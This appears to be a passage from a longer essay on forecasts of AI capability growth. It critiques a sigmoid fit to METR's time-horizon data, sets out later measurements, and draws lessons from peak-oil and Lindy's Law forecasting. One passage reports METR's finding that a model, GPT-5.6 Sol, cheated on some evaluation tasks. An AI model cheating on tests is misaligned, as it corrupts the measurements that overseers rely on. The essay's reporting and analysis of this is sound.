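Ge, Bastani and Bastani used 15 frontier models, those among the most capable at their release. The newest was OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, for which METR had measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. The three parameters of their sigmoid were a ceiling, a growth rate and a midpoint. The best fit put the midpoint on 6 June 2025, less than six months before the newest data point. Fits to short records tend to put the midpoint near the end of the data.

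The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential curve. These figures only make sense in squared minutes, since the longest horizon in the data was 162 minutes. So the sigmoid typically missed a model's horizon by about 5 minutes, and METR's curve missed by about 18.

The small error also limits how high the sigmoid can have risen. A mean squared error of 27.37 across 15 models gives a total of about 411, so the curve can't have missed any model by more than about 20 minutes. It therefore stood at about 182 minutes at most when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out. The sigmoid was past its midpoint by then and had covered more than half the distance to its ceiling, so the fit implied that horizons would never exceed about six hours.

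### Minutes or doublings

Most of the gap between the two results comes from how each method counts an error. Suppose a curve puts every model's horizon at twice its measured value:

| Model | Measured horizon | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | 0.001 | 1 |
| o3 | 110 minutes | 12,100 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 18,769 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 162 minutes | 26,244 | 1 |

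A fit that minimises squared error in minutes will closely follow the newest models, almost regardless of how poorly it fits the old ones. METR's fit uses logarithms, so the same proportional error counts equally for models from 2019 and 2025.

The newest models seemed to show a slowdown. The longest horizon grew by 27 minutes from April to August 2025 and by 25 minutes from August to November, over intervals of nearly equal length. Such nearly constant growth in minutes is typical of the middle of a sigmoid. The horizon was doubling about every 350 days in the first interval and every 430 in the second, compared with METR's average of 207. Anyone looking only at those models had some reason to suspect that growth had slowed, but on METR's logarithmic chart the two small gains barely changed a trend line that started in 2019.

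Logarithms suit these data better because METR's measurement errors are proportional. The 95% range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 to 350 minutes, and each end differs from the estimate by a factor of about 2.2. With that much uncertainty in the newest point, a curve that passes within 5 minutes of most models is probably following noise. However, errors shared by all the models would scale the whole sigmoid up or down without moving its inflection date, so the range overstates the uncertainty about that date. METR's method also has a weakness, because it gives a two-second horizon from 2019 as much weight as the latest result, although the 2019 figure has little bearing on whether growth slowed in 2025.

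The two mean squared errors are also a poor basis for choosing between the curves. A sigmoid approaches an exponential as its ceiling goes to infinity, so a sigmoid fitted to minimise a given error can always match or beat an exponential on the data used for fitting. METR's exponential was at a further disadvantage because METR never fitted it to minimise errors in minutes. Ge, Bastani and Bastani acknowledged that this made the comparison unfair, that they had tested their curves only on the data used for fitting, and that their models had more parameters. They presented a plateau as a plausible alternative to exponential growth and did not claim to have proved it.

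### Two sigmoids multiplied

Their second model splits capability into base capability, which comes from training on large amounts of data, and reasoning capability, which comes from later training that teaches an AI system to work through a problem in steps. Each follows its own sigmoid, and overall capability is the product of the two. The base sigmoid inflects in November 2024 and the reasoning sigmoid in June 2026.

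When quantities are multiplied, their percentage growth rates add. While both sigmoids are at an early stage, each contributes its full rate. As base capability saturates, its contribution fades, leaving only reasoning to drive growth, and when reasoning saturates too, growth stops. Ge, Bastani and Bastani proved a more general version for a chain of sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. Between inflection points, the growth rate is roughly proportional to the number of sigmoids that have not yet saturated, so continued growth requires breakthroughs that add new ones.

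The premise describes the past reasonably well, since reasoning models did supply much of the recent gain. But the model has no term for future breakthroughs, a weakness it shares with multi-cycle oil models. It predicts a plateau because it contains only two sigmoids. The paper acknowledges that one could divide capability further, for example into data and network design, and that the assumption that the components multiply needs testing.

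The date of the reasoning inflection was also hard to support because it lay about seven months after the newest data point. The model's two dates also fit awkwardly with the simple sigmoid's inflection date of 6 June 2025. The same researchers fitted both models to the same series, but the simple sigmoid placed the inflection in overall capability before the paper appeared, while the other model placed the reasoning inflection a few months afterwards.

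This second forecast was harder to refute quickly, because it stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and flattened only after that.

### What METR measured next

METR had already measured a model that did not fit the sigmoid, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It added the model to its page on 19 December 2025, before the Wharton paper came out, but the paper's 15 models did not include it. Opus 4.5 appeared in the same month as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and had a horizon of nearly five hours. The sigmoid's value for that month was about three hours or less, which was too low by nearly two hours. Without refitting the curve, adding Opus 4.5 would have raised the mean squared error from 27 to between 700 and 1,300. It would also have removed the apparent slowdown, because the horizon had been doubling about every 100 days from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5.

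Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the later horizons from METR's data file. The last column extends METR's original trend, a doubling every 207 days, from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% range (hours) | Original trend from o3 (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 | 2.7–10.4 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 | 3.3–13.6 | 4.1 |
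| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 | 5.3–60.6 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 | 3.9–11.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 | 3.1–12.8 | 5.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 | 8.5–55.1 | 6.2 |

The ranges are wide, and five of the six include horizons below the sigmoid's six-hour ceiling, so those five results cannot individually refute it. Only the range for the early version of Mythos Preview lies entirely above the ceiling. The models make a stronger case together because they share much of their error, and an error that inflated Opus 4.6's horizon would have inflated o3's as well.

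The order of the results also shows how easily progress can seem to plateau. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 both had horizons only about half as long as Opus 4.6's. Someone fitting a curve in March 2026 could have concluded that Opus 4.6's record would stand, but Mythos Preview broke it in April.

METR's original exponential also missed, because it was too low. Opus 4.6 had more than twice the horizon that the trend implied, and Mythos Preview had nearly three times. METR's later fit to models released since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days, with a range of 104 to 158, which does not overlap the range estimated in 2025. The two fits cover different periods, so the difference suggests faster growth in recent years rather than an error in the first calculation.

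Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made the same kind of error with more information. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she recounts forecasting in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, and she judged her forecasts for software far too conservative.

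METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) used a larger task set that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, this horizon is nearly fifteen times the longest in the Wharton data and more than six times the highest ceiling the sigmoid allowed. It also matches the upper end of Cotra's forecast, with a month of the year left.

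The claim that growth had passed its inflection point in June 2025 was therefore a premature saturation call. The second model is doing no better. If it followed METR's published trend until July 2026, it would have put the horizon at about 8 hours by then, but the lower end of Mythos Preview's range was already 8.5 hours in April. Since July the model has predicted a flattening, but METR has found continued doubling. There is only less than half a year of data, but so far it goes against the forecast.

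### Where the measurements became unreliable

As the horizon grew, METR ran out of tasks long enough to measure it. In January 2026 METR (2026) released a new version of the test with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but had timed people on only 5 of them. Only 5 of the test's 228 tasks took a person 16 hours or longer. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so Mythos Preview's figure of 17.4 hours is best read as at least 16 hours.

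Once a model completes nearly every task in a set, its score has little room to rise. Scores could then level off while ability kept growing, and a sigmoid fitted to them would reflect the test's upper limit. The Wharton fit did not have this problem, because its horizons were all below three hours. But it affects any attempt to judge the forecast between May and November 2026, when METR had no adequate tasks for the strongest models.

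METR reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some tasks, which made its horizon hard to measure. The estimate is about 11 hours if those attempts count as failures, about 71 if METR leaves them out, and more than 270 if they count as successes. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement, but even the lowest is almost twice the sigmoid's ceiling.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested whether the trend depends on METR's method by reworking the calculation to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that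 remains untested.

Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how difficult 228 tasks were for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed much of the 2-to-30-minute range in 2024, so growth that year looks faster on METR's chart than it would on a scale of difficulty. Models improving at a constant pace could have seemed to slow down after leaving that range, which may explain part of the pause in mid-2025.

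### The conference version

Ge, Bastani and Bastani revised the paper for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, where it appeared as a position paper, a format for arguing a viewpoint. They still claimed that a sigmoid fitted to METR's "current data" has its inflection point in the past, although by May that data included Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Their stated aim was still to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. In the abstract, they added a call for more rigorous evaluation of AI forecasts and better academic discussion, but did not address the newer measurements.

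Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, ranked the paper first in a mock hall of fame for misidentified sigmoids, because the next model released after the analysis broke away from the fitted curve. He also argued that the trend would probably continue for years, given how long it had already lasted. His ranking is fair as a judgment of the inflection date, but he ignores the authors' caveats. Their general warning also has some merit, since METR's exponential has needed a new doubling time within a year or so.

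Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had already published a better evaluation of the kind the authors asked for. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves on four measures of capability. Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted data left out of the fit, which removes much of the advantage that extra parameters gave the sigmoid. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

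### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It is a partial check on METR's series because it does not depend on how long people take to complete METR's tasks. Growth in frontier scores sped up in 2024, from about 8 to about 15 points a year. If capability had passed a turning point in mid-2025, one might expect smaller gains afterwards.

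Instead, the gains have grown. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, above the earlier trend and 5 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169. At the earlier pace, a 5-point gain would have taken about four months. Such gaps are approximate because the scores change. Lee had earlier given Astra 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

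METR used the index to study progress at Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities there have advanced roughly twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, so even the low end means faster growth. The result covers only one company, though it made several of the models that broke METR's records.

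The index has risen in a roughly straight line, while METR's horizons have risen exponentially. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay by Gregory Lewis, argues that the two charts show essentially the same trend with the vertical axis transformed. If so, a straight line on the index does not contradict an exponential in minutes, and neither is the true shape of progress. An inflection date also depends on the choice of axis. A logistic curve plotted in minutes grows fastest at its midpoint, but on a logarithmic axis the same curve flattens from the start and has no inflection. The failure of the implied ceiling does not depend on the axis, because a six-hour limit is the same limit on either scale.

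### Judgment and work inside companies

Most of METR's original tasks have answers a computer can check. Its November results also cover work that requires judgment, where the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and another in which models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar gap at Epoch AI, where none of six models, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard the group sets for its own employees.

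Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that extrapolations of METR's chart badly overstate what models can do in practice. He compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own research work. At 80% success, an extrapolation based on the Epoch index gave a horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

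These are good reasons not to treat a week-long horizon on METR's tasks as the ability to replace a week of an employee's work, but they do not support an inflection in June 2025. Naam's evidence concerns a different kind of work, where horizons started far lower and were still rising, and four months of OpenAI data is too little to locate a turning point.

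## Which lessons carry over from oil to AI trends

The claim that AI progress passed its turning point in June 2025 failed in much the same way as many peak-oil forecasts, but oil and AI differ in ways that affect which lessons carry over. This section compares claims that growth in either one is about to level off. In *Peak Robot*, Uprety instead likens the old alarm about oil to today's forecasts of superhuman AI, and thinks both distracted people from harm already under way.

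### New methods start new curves

In both fields, a new method has revived growth after an older one slowed. US oil output rose by 1.2 million barrels a day in 2014, the largest increase since records began in 1900, according to the EIA's *U.S. oil production growth in 2014 was largest* (2015). Most of the increase was tight oil, which could not have been predicted from curves fitted to conventional production, just as the oil later found with the seismograph in Illinois could not have been predicted from the state's early record.

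Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) describe a similar pattern in AI in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, the paper that dated the turning point to June 2025. They say that scaling became too expensive and that reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024, kept progress going. They write that people who know the field have to judge whether to expect another breakthrough of that size, because data alone cannot answer the question.

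The next method may arrive late or not at all. US oil output began to recover only in 2009, when it rose for the first time since 1991, according to the Department of Energy. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander describes how three or four generations of engines raised the airspeed record. Each improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it, until the last stopped at about 3,500 km/h and nobody was willing to pay for a successor.

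Readers of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, disagree about how soon AI companies would find a new method if scaling stalled. One reader expects all the companies to switch to looking for one. Another replies that the companies are competing, so they must already be trying every approach they can think of. The oil record only partly supports the first reader, because a strong incentive makes a new method more likely but doesn't determine when it will arrive. High prices did encourage drilling in tight rock, but the tight-oil boom came more than thirty years after the price shocks of the 1970s.

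The statistical lesson carries over best because it applies to growth curves for any quantity. A close fit to the rising part of the data is weak evidence of where the ceiling lies.

### A finite stock and an open scale

Hubbert started from a finite stock of oil, which limits total production and forces output to decline eventually. AI has no counterpart to either constraint. Running a model does not use up its ability, and old models remain when better ones appear. The best available capability therefore behaves more like cumulative oil production, which never falls, than like yearly output. Its growth could stop, but there is no reason to expect a decline afterwards. The AI equivalent of peak oil would be the moment of fastest improvement, and on a logistic curve half of the total gain would still be ahead.

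AI capability also has no natural unit, unlike oil, whose barrel was the same size in 1900 as in 2025. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially, but they stress that METR's time horizon is a statistical estimate, not a direct measurement of a physical quantity. Their own model puts tasks on a difficulty scale whose zero and unit are arbitrary. METR's scale is based on human working time, although for 29% of its 228 tasks that time is an expert's estimate because there were no usable timings. Epoch AI's index is not tied to any outside quantity, so a point on it has no meaning outside the index. The date when capability is halfway to its ceiling can therefore differ between scales.

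The inputs to AI, including chips, electricity, money and human-written text, are limited. Text is the most like an oil field, since people have written only so much of it. Alexander notes that researchers keep getting past "data walls" by inventing new ways to generate data, and that nobody knows how long they can continue.

One can derive a limit on capability from a limit on inputs only by knowing how much capability each unit of input will produce. The equivalent for oil is the recovery factor, which rises as extraction techniques improve but cannot exceed 100%. Nobody knows of a similar bound for AI. Hubbert based the ceiling in his best-known forecast on geologists' estimates. AI forecasters have no such estimates, so they have to infer the ceiling by fitting a curve to past growth, which has been the less reliable method even for oil.

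### How long an unexplained trend should last

A forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling might use the age of the trend instead. Alexander proposes this for cases of real ignorance, and says it is better to understand the process where possible. His default is Lindy's Law, the rule that something will last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, so it was seven years old when he wrote in May 2026. He gives a 22% chance that it will end within two more years.

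The figure follows from assuming that the observer has arrived at a random moment in the trend's life. The share of its life already over is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A seven-year-old trend ends within two years only if its total life is less than nine years, which means that more than 7/9 of it has passed. The chance of that is

1 − 7/9 = 2/9, or about 22%

In general, the chance that a trend of age a lasts at least another s years is a/(a + s). For the AI trend, which is seven years old, this gives a 50% chance of ending within seven years and a 59% chance of ending within ten. The rule therefore gives little support to forecasts that need a decade of steady growth.

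*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) gives a second way to derive the rule. Suppose a trend runs the same risk of ending every year, but nobody knows how large that risk is. Each year the trend survives is evidence that the risk is small, so its expected remaining life grows even though the risk itself hasn't changed. The same reasoning applies to Laplace's problem of drawing balls from an urn. If the first seven draws are all white and every mixture of black and white was equally likely at the start, the chance of at least one black ball in the next two draws is 20%.

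Ord also shows that the popular statement of the rule can be read in two ways. If the median remaining life equals the age, the chance of surviving to time t is a/t, as above. If the mean remaining life equals the age, the chance is (a/t)², which gives the AI trend a 40% chance of ending within two years. Alexander uses both "on average" and "median", but his 22% comes from the median version.

The starting date matters even more, because changing it can more than double the estimated chance that the trend will change, and the rule doesn't determine which date is right. Alexander writes that one should count from the last time the trend changed shape. If the arrival of reasoning models counts as such a change, the trend was only 20 months old in May 2026, and the chance of another change within two years was about 55%. That change could also be a speed-up.

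In *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) raises a more basic objection. Averaged over every moment at which someone might observe it, anything is seen in the first half of its duration by half of its observers, but this doesn't help predict how much longer a particular thing of known age will last. To illustrate this, Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to colleagues and offered J. Richard Gott, the astrophysicist who had popularised the rule, $1,000 bets that each of the six oldest would die before doubling its age. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six. Caves concludes that the rule is reasonable only when the forecaster can't identify any time scale, such as a dog's normal lifespan.

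### The duration rule and US oil in 1956

US oil production began in 1859, so it had grown, with interruptions, for 97 years when Hubbert gave his forecast. The rule puts the chance of a peak within the next 14 years at

1 − 97/111 = 14/111, or about 13%

It gives even odds that output would still be growing in 2053. The peak came in 1970.

This is only mild evidence against the rule, because an event with a 13% chance happens about one time in eight. A forecaster who had given the 1970 peak a 50% chance would deserve about four times as much credit for this case, but one case cannot show whether either forecaster's probabilities are reliable in general. The case was also not chosen at random. US oil is famous because it peaked, and 1956 is famous because Hubbert presented his forecast that year, when 87% of the growth period was over. If someone had applied the rule every year from 1859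 to 1970, growth would have continued for at least as long as it already had in the first half of those years but not in the second, whatever caused it to end. Total output has since passed the 1970 level, so it is debatable whether growth ended in 1970 or paused for a long time.

The oil case does show that the rule ignores the size of the stock. Another 97 years at the 1955 rate of 2.42 Gb a year, without any growth, would have required 235 Gb and brought total production to 287 Gb, far above both of Hubbert's ceilings. A forecaster who took any estimate of the stock seriously had a time scale, and Caves says to abandon the rule when there is one.

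It also matters what one counts. Ord notes that a version of the Lindy effect can apply to quantities other than time. By January 1956 the United States had produced 52.5 Gb, and at about 3 Gb a year it would produce another 42 Gb in 14 years. Counting the trend's age in barrels instead of years gives

1 − 52.5/94.5, or about 44%

The same rule, applied to the same country at the same date, gives 13% on one measure and 44% on the other. Barrels extracted are arguably a better measure than years of drilling, because depletion depends on how much oil people have taken out.

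AI forecasters face the same choice. If total use of some critical input doubled every year, applying the rule to that input would give a 75% chance of an end within two years, compared with Alexander's 22%. Nobody has shown that AI progress depends on a fixed stock, so this does not establish 75% as the right figure. But 22% does not follow from ignorance alone, because it assumes that calendar time is the right measure. The claim of ignorance is also an assumption. Alexander reports that forecasters who study the inputs expect growth at the current rate to remain possible for another few years, which is an estimate of the time scale.

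### When the exponential failed

Extending the curve can fail as badly as bending it too early. Hubbert found that US output grew by 7.9% a year from 1880 to 1930. Output in 1930 was about 0.90 Gb, and 25 more years at that rate would have brought it to

0.90 × 1.079²⁵, or about 6.0 Gb

The United States produced 2.42 billion barrels of oil in 1955, so the extrapolation was two and a half times too high. Starting the extrapolation from 1929, before the Depression cut demand, makes it three times too high.

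A forecaster in 1920 would have had a mixed experience. Growth from 1880 to 1920 averaged 7.3% a year, and extending it gives these figures:

| Year | Extrapolated from 1920 (Gb) | Actual output (Gb) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 0.63 | 0.76 | −17% |
| 1930 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0% |
| 1934 | 1.19 | 0.91 | +31% |
| 1955 | 5.2 | 2.42 | +117% |

The exact match in 1930 was partly luck, since output had been 1.01 Gb the year before. Still, the exponential was useful for about ten years, but not for 35.

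Exponential growth also ended long before the oil ran short. When the growth rate fell in about 1930, the United States had used well under a fifth of even Hubbert's lower estimate of its recoverable oil. AI progress could likewise slow far below its technical limit because budgets shrink or customers lose interest. Someone who then fitted an S-curve would mistake the lack of money or demand for a limit on what AI can do.

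### S-curves and local exponentials

One reason to expect an S-curve is that no growth in the physical world continues forever. An exponential forecast with no end date will therefore eventually be wrong, and its error will grow without limit. A modeller who draws a ceiling at least has to say where it is, which lets others check the reasons. AI progress depends on inputs whose growth must slow at some point, and Ge and colleagues are right that past breakthroughs do not guarantee new ones.

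The argument for a local exponential is that it needs only the growth rate, which early data can measure, and not the ceiling, which they usually cannot. A modeller who adds an arbitrary ceiling gets the general shape right but may forecast the next few years less accurately. Alexander gives two examples from outside AI. The United Nations kept projecting that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters kept expecting yearly solar installations to stop growing. He chose these to show forecasters predicting saturation too early. An engineer who had extrapolated the airspeed record would have made the opposite error, expecting growth to continue when it was about to stop.

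These positions conflict less than they seem to, because an S-curve far below its ceiling is nearly exponential. They differ on how far ahead the exponential holds. In the oil example, the exponential forecast worked for about one doubling and was badly wrong after three and a half. METR's recent doubling time is 129 days, or about four months. But counting doublings does not give a safe limit either, since measured horizons doubled nearly fifteen times from GPT-2 to the early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A forecaster who looked only one doubling ahead would have been unprepared for most of that growth. A sensible forecast uses the exponential for the near term and then widens to include both a plateau and faster growth.

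### Checks for a saturation claim

The failures in both fields suggest six checks for anyone who claims that growth is levelling off.

1. Name the ceiling and its source. A ceiling from geology, physics or a count of possible customers is independent evidence, while one from the fit only restates the assumption that the curve is an S. For AI, a limit on electricity or data counts only if the forecaster also explains how much capability those inputs will buy as methods improve.

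2. Refit the curve on shortened data. Remove the newest readings a few at a time and see where the turning point goes. If it stays close to the end of whatever data remain, the fit has not located it. A series of 15 AI models is short, but leaving out the last three takes minutes.

3. Report every ceiling that fits about as well as the best one. The usual margin of error assumes that the formula is right, so it is often far too narrow. If the acceptable ceilings have no upper limit, the data do not show saturation.

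4. Try other curves and other scales. A Gompertz curve may put the ceiling much higher than a logistic does. For AI, the forecaster should also fit logarithms, because errors in time horizons are roughly proportional. A turning point that appears on only one scale is weak evidence that progress itself has turned.

5. Ask which new method could start another rise. Hydraulic fracturing was in use by the early 1950s, half a century before it transformed US output, so candidates may already exist in an unpromising form. If the claim covers only one method, such as larger base models, the forecaster should say so before the total starts rising again.

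6. State in advance what would refute the claim. This needs a number, a date and a measurement that can still register growth at that level. The 2026 sigmoid reached half its ceiling in June 2025, when the longest measured horizon was just under two hours, which puts the ceiling at roughly four hours. Had its authors published that ceiling as a test, there would have been less room to argue about the measurements that followed.

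Hubbert's 1956 forecast for US oil does fairly well on these checks, because he gave the source of his ceiling and a peak date for each of the two values he used for it. It is weakest on new methods, because he left out oil in rock that nobody could yet exploit.

People who forecast continued growth should have to answer similar questions. Alexander puts the burden of proof on anyone who says AI will never reach some alarming level, and asks them for either a model of the process or a reason to reject Lindy's Law. That is fair, but someone who predicts that AI will reach that level by a given year also needs to say which inputs must keep growing until then and what result would show the trend had broken.
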